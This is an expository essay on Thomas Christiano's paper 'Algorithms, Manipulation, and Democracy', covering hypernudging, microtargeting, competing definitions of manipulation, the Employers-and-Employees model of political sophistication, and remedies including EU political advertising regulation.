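# Thomas Christiano's "Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy"

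## The paper and the theory of democracy behind it

*Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2021) is a paper in political philosophy by Thomas Christiano, a professor of philosophy and law at the University of Arizona. Christiano asks how algorithmic communications affect the equality of citizens in a democracy. These are messages for which algorithms use data about people to choose the content, timing or recipients. The paper came out online on 15 November 2021 and then in the January 2022 issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, which was on the political philosophy of data and AI. The issue's editors, Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar (2022), wrote in *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* that other disciplines and philosophers working on ethics had already written a good deal about these technologies, while political philosophers had written rather little.

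Christiano came to the subject from democratic theory. His book *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) is about the authority of democracy and its limits. Much of the paper's reasoning about voters and information comes from his law review article *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019).

Christiano argues that algorithmic communications take money and expertise, so wealthier groups will pay for most of them. The people who receive them differ greatly in how well they can judge a political message, largely because of their schooling and jobs, for which they are not fully responsible. Together, these inequalities let some citizens steer others towards ends that the others would reject if they understood more, which he thinks violates political equality. His main remedy is to strengthen the weaker side through better education and more democratic workplaces.

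Christiano also warns that algorithms may polarize an electorate, spread fake news and damage public deliberation, but he mostly leaves these dangers aside. A society in which algorithms misled everyone equally would be badly off, but it would not have the problem this paper is about.

### The techniques

Filtering is the use of algorithms to select what a user sees. A news feed, for example, may put some posts at the top and leave others out. Christiano uses the word without defining it, but Zimmermann and colleagues describe the same thing when they write of algorithms "automatically selecting what we do and do not see".

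A nudge, in the sense that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in 2008, influences a choice through the way the options are presented, without removing any option or changing its cost by much. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging. A hypernudge is a nudge that updates the presentation as new data arrive. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, who introduced the term, compared a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps (Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*). The hump is the same for everyone and slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers. The navigation system tracks the car and the traffic, and when the driver ignores a suggestion, it works out a new one from the car's current position. It adjusts to the individual driver and to patterns among drivers generally, and the data go back to the company, which can use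 them for other purposes.

Christiano borrows the example of a driver who makes a wrong turn and gets new directions. Recommender systems, the software that suggests items to a person based on their past choices and those of similar people, work the same way, since every book a customer buys changes the next suggestions. None of this is sinister in itself. The driver has picked the destination and would soon notice if the directions led somewhere else. Christiano worries about people who have only a vague idea of where they want to go, and he thinks there are many of them in politics.

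Microtargeting means sending messages to narrowly defined groups whose data suggest that the messages will move them. A campaign can use it to get supporters to the polls or to shift opinion on an issue. Christiano uses "digital gerrymandering" to mean a combination of targeting and hypernudging, in which someone picks out people with certain characteristics and nudges them to vote or take some other political action. The phrase comes from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. In his New Republic article *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, he imagined the head of Facebook showing most users a reminder to vote but withholding it from those whose "likes" suggested politics he opposed. Those users might never learn that there had been a reminder. Zittrain's definition covers only a site that distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda, while Christiano's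 is broader and could also cover a party or a lobby.

When Christiano wrote, it was an open question how much these techniques could achieve in politics. He acknowledges that studies of their effects on political participation were "still in their infancy" and that most of the research on hypernudging and microtargeting dealt with commerce. A footnote refers to Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, who argued in their 2018 book *Network Propaganda* that algorithmic communications did not yet have an outsized influence on politics. They found polarization mostly on the right, among people who made little use of social media. In his conclusion, Christiano calls the whole argument "extremely speculative" and offers it as a framework for thinking about the issue. The paper is therefore best read as explaining why it would be an injustice, and not merely a nuisance, if algorithmic messages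 could move large numbers of poorly informed citizens.

### Political equality

The injustice depends on a view of what democracy is for. People have deep interests in shaping the society they live in, they disagree about what it should be like, and everyone's judgment is somewhat biased. Christiano argued in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that, under these conditions, a democratic assembly treats people publicly as equals by giving each an equal say in collective decisions. The principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective power over those decisions, known as political equality, follows from this.

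The principle makes an exception for unequal power that leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. A parliament might be an example, since its members have far more power than their voters, but voters without any representatives might get very little done. The exception answers the old "levelling down" objection that egalitarians must see some good in making the better-off worse off even when nobody gains. Christiano and Will Braynen replied in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down* (2008) that, under a properly stated principle of equality, a state in which everyone is better off is better than one in which everyone is worse off. This matters for algorithms because one could make citizens more equal by making the well informed as easy to mislead as everyone else, and Christiano's principle gives no reason to want that.

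Most democracies promise equal votes, freedom of expression and association, and the right to run for office. Christiano calls a system that secures these "minimally egalitarian democracy" and argues that it would be enough if everyone were completely informed. Citizens would then know who was promoting which policy, would have thought hard about their own interests and the common good, and would see how each policy affected both.

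The economist Anthony Downs had reached a similar result decades earlier. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), he argued that when citizens have perfect knowledge, none of them can change another's vote, and a government that wants votes has to give every citizen's preferences the same weight. When knowledge is imperfect, some voters become unsure and need facts. Persuaders supply the facts that help their own side, and anyone who can pay to do this sways more votes than their own. Downs's argument doesn't assume that anyone lies, since a biased selection of true facts is enough to sway voters.

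Equal votes and rights might not secure complete equality even in the fully informed world, because a minority that loses every vote has its rights and still gets nothing. Christiano addressed this problem in a separate article in 1995. But the argument about algorithms depends only on the weaker claim that equal votes are not enough when information is scarce and unevenly spread.

### Informational power

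Informational power is Christiano's term for what the fully informed world has and the real one lacks. Its two dimensions are the ability to obtain and understand political information and the ability to spread it.

Understanding, in this sense, requires citizens to have some worked-out idea of their own interests and of the common good, and to be able to tell which parties are pursuing these and whether their policies are working. Christiano compares a person who has a vote and a right to speak, but lacks this ability, to someone who owns a car without knowing how to drive it or where to go. Such a person can have an effect, for instance by hitting somebody, but cannot reliably get anywhere. This is why the principle of political equality concerns *effective* power.

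If power is the ability to get what one wants, then informational power is hard to measure, because people often come to want something else as they learn more. Christiano raised this difficulty in 2019 and did not fully resolve it. Judging that one citizen is better informed than another may require a view about their real interests, and a democracy is supposed to stay neutral on that across a wide range of values. He points out that schools achieve something like this neutrality when they teach things that are useful for very different aims, but he accepts that there are limits to this.

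Spreading information costs money. Christiano observes that election campaigns and broadcasting are expensive, as were the services of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that sold data-driven targeting to political campaigns. He therefore expects the top income groups to finance most algorithmic communications. He cites the usual view that campaign money in the United States comes mainly from the top 10% by income, and that the top 1% have an outsized influence even within that group. Better-off people also tend to hold different opinions from everyone else, most obviously in being less supportive of redistribution. His source on campaign money is a book from 1992, and he infers from the cost of algorithmic messages that their funding follows a similar pattern. That inference would be weaker if targeted messages became cheap enough for anyone to send.

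A group that is ahead in both respects has what Christiano calls a massive advantage. It can practise objective manipulation, his term for influence that is aimed impersonally at many people and exploits flaws in their reasoning for which they are not responsible.

### Why citizens know so little

Christiano does not blame the less informed for not reading up, and his reason comes from Downs. Information takes time to gather even when it costs no money, so a sensible person stops when finding out more is no longer worth it. Someone looking for an apartment, for example, stops viewing when one more visit is unlikely to turn up anything better. Christiano uses the term "low-information rationality" for deciding sensibly on little information because gathering more isn't worthwhile.

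As an example with invented numbers, suppose a voter is reading about a proposed change to property tax. The first batch of reading is worth 10 points to the voter, the second 6, the third 3 and the fourth 1. Each batch takes an hour, and an hour spent on other things is worth 4 points. The voter stops after two batches, because the third is worth less than the hour it would take. A second voter, who deals with tax law at work, reads the same material in half the time, so each batch takes up time worth only 2 points. This voter reads three batches. Although neither voter is lazy or foolish, the second knows more after an hour and a half than the first does after two hours.

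The second voter's head start is an example of free information, the knowledge and skills that people pick up as a by-product of school, work or conversation. Downs mentions small talk with friends, the newspaper at the barber's and the radio on the drive to work. Free information also determines whether a person looks for more, because someone who knows nothing about a subject cannot tell what learning more would be worth. Christiano later bases a model of employers and employees on this point.

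The meaning of the points is disputed. For Downs, they measure what a voter gains by voting for the right party, multiplied by the chance that this one vote decides the election. That chance is so small that most citizens would be irrational to spend any effort on political information. Christiano rejects this conclusion as part of a "crude Downsian model", in which citizens are mainly self-interested, act only as individuals, and can act well only on reasons they grasp themselves. He thinks these assumptions are not part of Downs's own picture, but the 1957 article comes close to the first two, because each citizen in it asks which government would benefit him most and takes everyone else's behaviour as given.

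The evidence against the crude model is fairly strong. The model implies that educated people should know no more about politics than anyone else, and perhaps less, since they are better placed to see how little one vote counts. In fact they know more. The model also does not easily explain why groups that win the vote tend to do better afterwards, as Black southerners and many poor whites did in the United States after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, according to the economic historian Gavin Wright. Christiano proposes instead that many people inform themselves to do their fair share in a common effort, much as they sort their recycling. They still stop at some point, but later than Downs predicted. How much later is unclear, and Christiano admits that nobody has a clear model of how this motive works in citizens.

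### Relying on other people

Between 30 and 60 per cent of respondents get basic questions wrong in surveys of political knowledge. Christiano finds this sobering but less damning than it looks, because people do about as badly when asked what is in their food or how their machines work, yet they eat and drive without much trouble by relying on what other people know. A driver trusts the car because a mechanic has looked at it, and a patient takes a pill without having read the trials. Nobody could check all of this personally while doing a job or bringing up children, and a modern economy is productive partly because people don't try to.

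Politics works the same way. Voters take cues from a party, a union, a newspaper or a friend who follows politics, and this can serve their ends well, provided that those giving the cues act on reasons that also matter to the voters. It may even be efficient for different people to know different things.

Relying on others becomes a weakness when they are careless or have purposes of their own, and the person relying on them cannot tell. Someone who has always left the car to a mechanic has no skill to fall back on if the mechanic is a cheat. Christiano adds that these networks vary greatly in quality, so some people face more risk than others. A patient with a bad doctor may have a cousin who is a nurse, but a voter whose family, friends and workmates know no more about a tax bill than the voter does may have to rely on whatever appears on television or on a phone.

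## When an algorithmic message counts as manipulation

A voter who depends on a phone for political news will hear from both people who are honestly mistaken and people who exploit the voter's ignorance. Christiano needs a definition of manipulation to tell them apart. The usual definitions concern one person's motives in dealing with another, and he doubts that they suit a democracy, where one message may go to millions of strangers.

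### Three definitions he rejects

Cass Sunstein proposed defining manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's ability to reason. Christiano objects that people often reason badly without realising it and pass their bad reasoning on. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that the new mayor must have caused a factory to close, since it closed a month after the election. The argument is poor, and the neighbour may accept it without much thought, but the man isn't manipulating anyone if he believes it himself.

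The philosopher Allen Wood defines manipulation more strictly, as undercutting or subverting the target's rational abilities. Christiano accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks that manipulators often just exploit an existing weakness. A salesman who knows that a customer never reads the small print can profit from the habit without impairing the customer's ability to reason.

On a third definition, which Christiano bases on work by Christian Coons and Michael Weber, manipulators are indifferent to whether the target reaches a belief or decision in a justified way. Christiano gives two counterexamples. Someone can manipulate with regret, wishing that good reasons would work but caring more about the result. And someone can give reasons that both sides consider excellent while being willing to use a trick instead. This person has a manipulative character, but it isn't clear that they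 have manipulated anyone.

Christiano doubts that anyone will find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for wrongful manipulation, so he offers only a sufficient one. A case of wrongful manipulation that doesn't meet it is therefore not a counterexample, though it may show that the condition covers too little.

### The sufficient condition

The condition has four parts. In an invented example, a campaign against an inheritance tax tells a shopkeeper that her children will lose the shop because of the tax, although the law exempts small businesses.

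A message counts as manipulation only if it works through a flawed process of reasoning, which here is an argument with a false premise. The flaw could also be fear, anger or pride that interferes with the target's thinking, or a hasty inference such as guilt by association. The influencer must know that the process works because of the target's weakness, as the campaign does if it knows about the exemption and expects the shopkeeper not to. The target must be unaware of the flaw or unable to correct it. Finally, the purposes of the influencer and the target must conflict. With plenty of time and no flaws in her reasoning, the shopkeeper would reach a conclusion that the campaign does not want, perhaps that the tax is a good idea.

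Manipulation need not be secret, because a person's inability to correct a flaw is enough. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, agree that one can manipulate people openly, since many biases still affect people who know about them. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also holds that manipulation is sometimes overt.

The conflict of purpose is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on what a person would have concluded under much better conditions, and people's political aims change as they learn.

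### What "objective" adds

The shopkeeper's case could be a private conversation, but objective manipulation is directed at many people. A person or group starts a process that takes advantage of flaws in people's reasoning and reaches them impersonally. Most may ignore it, but even a low chance of success with each person can make the effort worthwhile, Christiano writes, "as long as the harvest is sufficient". The sender must intend to set back people's appreciation of reasons, or at least welcome that effect.

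A message also counts as objective manipulation only if its targets are not responsible for falling for it. Someone who has every opportunity to see through the rhetoric but lets himself be carried away is not a victim of objective manipulation. Both sides may be acting wrongly in such a case, and public deliberation would suffer if it happened all the time, but Christiano doesn't think it would threaten political equality. That threat arises when citizens are systematically divided into those who manipulate and those who are manipulated.

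Christiano does not explain how the objective version relates to the sufficient condition. On the most natural reading, it keeps the flaw and the conflict of purpose but no longer requires the sender to know anything about a particular target. On that reading, the clause on responsibility has an odd result. If the false message about the tax reaches a tired warehouse worker and a retired accountant who could have checked it in two minutes, the campaign has objectively manipulated the worker but perhaps not the accountant.

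### Pensions, books and medicine

Christiano tests these ideas on examples from outside politics. In the best-known nudge, an employer enrols workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, and many more end up with a pension than if they had to opt in. Workers who definitely don't want a pension opt out, while some stay because they like the plan. Others stay enrolled only out of inertia, and Christiano says the default manipulates them because the designer was counting on that inertia. He thinks this usually doesn't wrong them, since their purposes don't conflict with the designer's and they get what they would have chosen with more time and a clearer head.

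Commercial nudges generally serve the seller, so the conflict of interest is sharper. Politics lies somewhere in between. An activist may honestly believe a policy is good for the listener, but he may be wrong, and he also has interests of his own. Christiano considers political persuasion fully legitimate when the persuader acknowledges that his interests may differ from the listener's, and manipulative when he does not. Manipulation becomes wrongful when it also exploits flaws in reasoning for an end the listener would reject if more fully rational.

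Christiano's own experience of online bookselling is much less harmful. Most of the books Amazon recommends to him are too far from his work or ones he has already read, though occasionally one is useful. Amazon wants him to buy, and its system relies on the availability heuristic, the tendency to choose from whatever has most recently come to one's attention. But this has little effect on a scholar who knows the literature, so at worst the recommendations waste his time.

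Suppose instead that he urgently needs treatment to stay alive, knows very little about medicine, and consults a privately run recommender system whose owner profits from the most expensive option. He is frightened, and the system may be very good at predicting what he will respond to. It "may nearly determine" his choice. But ignorance and fear alone don't amount to manipulation. A conscientious doctor deals with patients in this state every day and can present the options in a way that suits their needs, and someone could design a recommender system to do the same.

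Christiano concludes that acts "do not in themselves manipulate people". Whether a message manipulates depends partly on who receives it, so the same message may exploit one person and help another. An emotional appeal may frighten one reader into a bad decision and give another sympathy for people they had never thought about. Laws that restrict advertising to children more than advertising to adults already reflect a similar idea. Identifying manipulative algorithmic messages therefore requires knowing who received them and why the sender chose those people, as well as what the messages say.

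### Small effects on many people

Even a fairly benign influence may matter if it reaches enough people. Christiano gives the example of 10 million people who each have a .001 per cent chance of buying what the recommender suggests, and says this would lead to ten thousand purchases. The correct figure is 100, because .001 per cent is 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand purchases would need a chance of 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. He probably multiplied 10 million by .001 and then wrote "percent" after the figure.

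Small chances do add up, but this point is weaker in politics than in commerce. Ten thousand extra sales bring in the same money whether the country has 10 million people or 100 million, but an election result depends on the margin. Even if every voter it moves switches from the winner to the loser, a message that moves one voter in a thousand can reverse a result only if the gap is below 0.2 percentage points. If it moves .001 per cent of voters, the gap must be below 0.002 points. Some elections are very close, however, and targeting matters partly because it lets a campaign concentrate on the districts where they are.

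The chance must also be the *increase* the message causes, because people who would have voted that way anyway don't count. If the other side sends equally effective messages, the effects of the two may largely cancel out. Christiano has a reason to think they won't, because he expects wealthier groups to pay for most of the messages.

### What is new about algorithms

Yeung and others argue that hypernudging is especially troubling because it is opaque, relies on surveillance and exploits biases. Christiano is not convinced that any of these features is distinctive. He doesn't know how advertisers choose what to show him on television either, or why a bookshop puts certain books in its window. Complex algorithms are obscure even to their programmers, but he asks whether this obscurity is different in kind from that of a professionally designed election campaign. Door-to-door canvassers also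 keep records on the people they visit, so that they can remind only their supporters to vote, though he admits that this is far less intrusive than the surveillance behind hypernudging.

Whether an algorithm exploits people's biases depends on who uses it. The same methods could be used to show people opinions they disagree with. Christiano says this seldom happens because of polarization and because algorithms have mainly served advertisers, who have little interest in contrary ideas.

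The new elements, in Christiano's view, are the scale of the data, the precision of the targeting, and the speed at which algorithms calculate and update both. These may make manipulation worse, but he thinks they could conceivably also help, for instance by finding people who are open to changing sides.

Christiano may be too quick to set opacity aside. Anyone can see a poster or a television advertisement, including opponents and journalists who can point out that it is misleading. A message that only a few thousand selected people receive may escape this scrutiny, so precise targeting itself produces a form of secrecy. Benn and Lazar think tailored advertisements exploit biases in much the same way as other advertisements, but add that customers might resist if they knew that the seller was giving other people a different and perhaps conflicting message. By Christiano's own standard, persuasion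 becomes manipulative when it hides a possible conflict of interest, and a campaign that tells pensioners one thing and students another can hide such a conflict.

### Whose intention?

Christiano attributes the manipulation to people because, even when a deep-learning system selects the targets, it does so for ends a programmer has set. This seems right for a campaign that orders messages to frighten a certain group, but it is less clear for a platform whose owners only want people to stay longer.

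Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The engineer measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows people extreme right-wing videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos and others watch in horror, but both groups keep watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen.

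Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that accounts of manipulation that rely on intentions fail in such cases, because the intention cannot be convincingly attributed to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions, and companies' public statements are too carefully controlled to be good evidence of them. A harm can be foreseeable for the organisation as a whole without any one employee being able to foresee it. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is more controversial still. Graff is discussing Robert Noggle's and Marcia Baron's accounts, not Christiano's, but the objection applies to any definition that requires a knowing influencer.

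Manipulation is somewhat easier to establish if the sender need only *welcome* the damage to people's reasoning. If a company learns that its feed works by making people angry and decides to leave it alone, nobody has to prove that it planned this from the start. The decision to carry on is some evidence of its attitude. But welcoming something is still a state of mind, so the question of whose mind it is remains. Companies may also welcome only the profits and be indifferent to the effect on people's reasoning. Graff cites a Facebook document, leaked in 2017, according to which the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements. The document suggests that the company had the means to exploit these moods, but it doesn't settle whether anyone intended or welcomed their exploitation.

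The clause doesn't cover a company that never looks into the effects of its algorithm. Graff's alternative would, because it counts online influence as wrongful, other things being equal, if the influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. This treats the wrong as a kind of negligence, like that of a landlord who meant no harm but whose unmaintained building collapsed on the tenants.

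Manipulation can also be defined without requiring intention. According to the Cardiff article, *Manipulative Machines* (2022), by Pepp and three co-authors, proposes that a feature that bypasses people's rational decision-making counts as manipulation only if its tendency to do so partly explains why the feature is there. The Instagram algorithm meets this condition, since it shows the videos because they keep people watching. The article contrasts this with the case of Daniel, who has been sober for three months and suddenly wants to get drunk when he sees a stranger who resembles his former partner. The stranger's face affects Daniel in much the same way, but that effect doesn't help explain why the stranger looks like that.

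Graff thinks this goes in the right direction, but objects that it is often impossible to explain what a deep-learning system does. The objection matters more to a regulator who has to prove manipulation than to a philosopher trying to define it. Even a regulator may only need to know what the company trained the system to maximise.

Christiano could accept most of this. His condition is only sufficient and Pepp's is necessary, so they don't contradict each other. He also has reason to care less about intentions than most writers on manipulation do. If poorly informed citizens regularly act against their own aims because of what a feed shows them, their power is not equal to that of better-informed citizens, whatever anyone at the company intended. So "intended or welcomed" only partly answers Graff, but that gap matters less for an argument about equality than for one about blame.

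### Indifference again

The indifference definition of manipulation is worth reconsidering because a refined version avoids one of Christiano's counterexamples. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, counts an influence as manipulation when the influencer wants a result and did not choose the method in order to show people reasons. Under this definition, a politician who puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement because the picture will stir up racial hatred is manipulating voters, and someone who sets a recommender system to show whatever holds people's attention is manipulating them too.

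This deals with the regretful manipulator, who would prefer to give reasons but chose the method because it works, and the regret doesn't change that. The other counterexample is the opportunist who happens to give good reasons. Klenk accepts that the opportunist is manipulating. In his view, influence that reveals reasons only by chance is still manipulation, just as someone trying to deceive may accidentally cause a true belief.

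Christiano thinks that whether something is manipulation depends partly on the target's condition. Klenk thinks it depends only on the influencer's side, although the target's vulnerability may make the manipulation morally worse. Klenk's account has the advantage of covering careless companies, and it may not even require an intention, because we can often explain an influence by its function. But it also covers a campaign that tells voters the truth about a hospital closure solely because polls show that this wins votes. That seems too broad for a theory of political equality, since these voters have learned something relevant to their own aims and, if anything, have gained power.

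### Wrongs to groups

Benn and Lazar turn from individual targets to the structure as a whole. They hold that undermining someone's decision-making power in order to change their behaviour is manipulation, but they think online advertising has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour. They worry about "stochastic manipulation", which hardly affects most individuals but can shift a group's behaviour. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point may be enough to change the result of an election.

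Benn and Lazar argue that low odds of success make the wrong to each person less serious. Suppose someone tries a trick on 25 people with little chance of success, and it works on one. If that success were as bad as one that was certain, and if failed attempts were nearly as bad as successful ones at the same odds, then each of the 24 failures would be nearly as bad as a certain success. Benn and Lazar find this implausible, and conclude that a manipulator who is unlikely to succeed shows less disrespect. Not everyone will accept that failed attempts are nearly as bad as successful ones, since the person who fell for the trick seems to have much more to complain about than the others.

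Christiano needn't take a side on this. He, Benn and Lazar agree that the main problem is one of power, but he is concerned with better-off citizens influencing less informed ones, while they worry about a few technology companies and skilled operators having power over everybody else. Benn and Lazar also point out that people who merely believe that algorithms are controlling their fellow citizens will stop trusting those citizens, even if the algorithms have very little effect.

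Pham, Rubel and Castro go further in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, arguing that manipulation can damage an election's legitimacy without depriving any individual voter of autonomy. They adapt Klenk's definition to groups, so that the manipulator wants a group to do something and disregards whether the tactic reveals any reasons to do it. Their main example is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where one large party drew its support mainly from Indo-Caribbean voters and the other mainly from Afro-Caribbean voters.

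A protest movement called "Do So" began when a pensioner, Percy Villafana, stood with crossed arms and refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. It spread on Facebook. According to Pham and colleagues, Cambridge Analytica then worked to turn it into a youth campaign against voting, largely through graffiti that seemed to come from young people. The company, which was working for the mainly Indo-Caribbean party, expected young people on both sides to enjoy the campaign, but thought the Indo-Caribbean ones would vote anyway because their parents would tell them to.

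Alexander Nix, who later ran Cambridge Analytica, said in a talk meant to win customers that the campaign produced a difference of about 40 per cent in turnout among 18- to 35-year-olds and swung the election by about 6 per cent. Pham and colleagues mention his reputation for exaggeration and call the effect of the company's work unclear. Nix later denied that the company had ever engaged in voter suppression and said the campaign was a protest against corruption.

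If the account of the plan is correct, the campaign comes close to objective manipulation. It was impersonal, it needed only some people to respond, and it had a hidden purpose. Anyone who stayed at home believing that the campaign was a spontaneous protest against all politicians relied on a false premise they could hardly have checked. But some young people were already disgusted with politics and might have abstained even if they had known who was paying for the graffiti, and on Christiano's definition the campaign did not manipulate them.

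Pham and colleagues reply, in effect, that the wrong is done to young voters as a group. Each abstainer might, on reflection, be able to stand by the decision not to vote, but the group could not, because the campaign ignored its members' shared interest in voting and reduced their turnout. This is hard to accept if it means that the group has a will apart from its members. It makes more sense as a failure of coordination, which Benn and Lazar think stochastic manipulation exploits. One young person loses almost nothing by not voting, but if thousands stay at home, politicians have less reason to care about any of them.

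The case illustrates hidden mass influence better than it illustrates algorithms, since so much of the campaign was painted on walls. It also doesn't quite match the inequality Christiano describes. The plan relied on young people in two ethnic groups responding differently to their parents, and nothing in Nix's account suggests that those who stayed home knew less about politics than those who voted.

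## Why some citizens are easier to manipulate, and the proposed remedies

The Trinidad campaign divided young voters by how they would respond to their parents. Christiano worries about a different division, between people who have learned about politics through their schooling and jobs and people who have not. He explains it with a two-group model that builds on Downs's idea of free information.

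### Employers and Employees

The Employers in the model are businesspeople, lawyers and other professionals. Law and politics affect whether their work succeeds, so they have to know a fair amount about both, and they earn bonuses when things go well. The Employees do simple work that hardly involves law or politics. They have no union and no say in running the firm, so they follow orders, ignore the consequences and care only about a steady wage. The two groups hardly mix outside work.

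Suppose a city proposes a new payroll tax. A restaurant owner has to find out when it starts, which firms are exempt and what it will cost her. A friend who is a lawyer tells her about a court challenge, and another who is a builder describes a similar tax in the next city. Her friends may even informally divide up the work of following law and politics. Her dishwasher, Downs's own example of a badly placed worker, doesn't need to learn about the tax to do his job. His friends and relatives have similar jobs and can't tell him much about it, so he relies on whatever catches his attention on television or social media. If he grew up in a poor American neighbourhood, he probably also went to a worse school, because property taxes there bring in little money.

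The owner also learns to judge whom to believe, because her accountant, her suppliers and the inspectors often contradict one another.

The gap then grows, because the owner knows enough to see what she doesn't know. She looks for more information, and what she learns about this tax makes the next budget easier to follow. The dishwasher has seldom learned from a bad outcome that his information was wrong, so he has little reason to look further. When a campaign sends both of them a video claiming that the tax will close half the city's restaurants, she knows that most restaurants are exempt, while he may fear for his job. Christiano expects people in the dishwasher's position to be more open to emotional messages, to weak information that merely looks relevant, and to messages that confirm what they already believe. He says that everyone is vulnerable to some degree, but some people are much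 more vulnerable than others.

Christiano attributes these differences entirely to people's positions in the division of labour and doesn't assume that anyone is innately cleverer than anyone else. Employees can recognise their interests and notice when something harms them, but they have less sense of how the political system might help. The model describes only broad tendencies, so some unskilled workers may still have political sophistication, which is the knowledge and skill needed to connect one's aims with parties and policies and to judge political messages. Employees can also advance their interests to some extent by supporting a party that shares them, which takes little knowledge. Christiano thinks this is a weaker basis for choosing candidates, because politicians respond more to people who know something about policy.

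The model leaves out a large middle group of employees, such as nurses, teachers and civil servants, who deal with law and public policy all the time. Downs himself counted government employees among the well-informed. The model also leaves out what people learn from being subject to the decisions of state agencies. A dishwasher who has dealt with the housing office and the immigration service may know things that a restaurant owner has never had to learn. Christiano could reply that knowing how an office treats people is different from knowing who could change its rules. But the owner's knowledge has gaps too. She learns little about foreign policy from years of handling payroll taxes, and on that subject she may be about as easy to mislead as anyone else.

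### The argument in steps

The model is part of a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Political messages, including algorithmic ones, are expensive to spread, so better-off citizens pay for most of them.
2. Better-off citizens have different aims, on average, from other citizens, and the messages they pay for tend to favour those aims.
3. Political sophistication is unequal, and worse-off citizens have the least of it because of their schools and jobs.
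4. People with little political sophistication are easier to manipulate.
5. People are not responsible for lacking knowledge that they do not know they lack.
6. Citizens should have equal shares of effective power, except where inequality gives the less powerful more of it.
7. Therefore, these inequalities of money and sophistication violate political equality.

Steps 1 to 4 are factual, and evidence could refute them. The principle of political equality in step 6 is moral. The claim about responsibility is partly factual and partly moral, because it depends on whether people know what they are missing and whether not knowing excuses them.

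The conclusion holds even if no one has manipulated anybody. For Christiano, the inequality lies in what the groups are able to do, and objective manipulation is one way of using the greater power. If targeted messages turned out to have hardly any effect, only the claim that algorithms make the inequality worse would fail, because the dishwasher would still be less able than the owner to get what he wants from politics.

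Online advertising can be fairly cheap, which weakens the claim about who pays. Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for more transparent political advertising, reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that German parties and other political actors spent around €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. That is less than 25 cents for each of roughly 60 million eligible voters. Wealthy groups can still buy more than others, but a large union could afford a campaign on that scale.

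Christiano writes that people on lower incomes tend to favour redistribution more, "at least when they are informed". A low-paid worker who opposes it after watching advertisements may have been manipulated or may simply disagree, and we can't tell which from his income. Christiano adds that those who pay for the messages need not intend to favour their own interests. But a donor who sincerely believes the messages is not knowingly exploiting anyone, so some of this influence may be unequal without being manipulative.

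### Responsibility for not knowing

Christiano's argument about responsibility begins with the difference between negative and positive rights. A negative right protects people from interference, while a positive right obliges others to provide something. Society often provides for people up to a point and leaves the rest to them. For example, once people have had an education that prepares them for work, nobody may stop them from taking a job, but nobody owes them a particular one.

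This is fair only if people can see what they need to seek. Unlike people who lack a job, people who lack political knowledge may not realise that there is anything to look for, particularly if everyone they know does similar work. Christiano compares them to children, whom nobody blames for failing to arrange their own education.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because many adults are aware that they know little about politics. The dishwasher may say that he doesn't follow it. But he may have no idea how following it would benefit him, so he can't sensibly weigh an evening's reading against an evening with his children. He has a weaker excuse if his sister keeps telling him about the tax. Christiano's introduction makes the more modest claim that people are not "entirely responsible" for their lack of information, which fits such cases better. But his definition of objective manipulation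 seems to require that the victim is not responsible at all.

### Changing what platforms show

Christiano considers three strategies: changing what platforms show people, improving the social conditions in which middle-class and poorer citizens learn about politics, and helping a wider range of associations pay for political communication.

A law could require platforms to show every user some diversity of opinion. Christiano compares this to the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues until its repeal in the late 1980s. As a lesser remedy, platforms could attach warnings to material that seems highly manipulative and dubious. But his own model suggests that diversity is a limited remedy, because a dishwasher who sees three conflicting videos about the payroll tax gains information without becoming better at judging it.

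The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers paid political messages, not the diversity of feeds. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and requires political advertisements to be clearly labelled and to show who paid for them and what they cost. Online, advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it from the people concerned and have their explicit, separate consent to use it for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as political opinions, or target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. They must also disclose which groups they target, what kinds of data they use, and whether an AI system is involved. A pilot public database of online political advertisements opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU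 political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

Two of the largest sellers, Meta and Google, have left the market. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) called the requirements "unworkable", and the company stopped carrying such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram on 6 October 2025. Who Targets Me argues that the withdrawals helped the far right. The AfD, a far-right German party, accounted for only 2.75 per cent of political advertising on the major platforms before the 2025 election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. So the AfD lost little when the advertisements stopped, and algorithmic feeds still reward emotional messages. These figures suggest that a party can do well online without paying much, which raises doubts about Christiano's emphasis on money, though they don't show how many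 votes the advertisements were worth.

In *Democracy Needs Reach*, Brown (2026) also wants to change the algorithms, but mainly for the sake of people who speak. Brown argues that citizens should have an equal opportunity for political influence, which includes a chance to reach an audience. According to research that Brown cites, the top 1 per cent of Twitter users got far more attention than the other 99 per cent combined.

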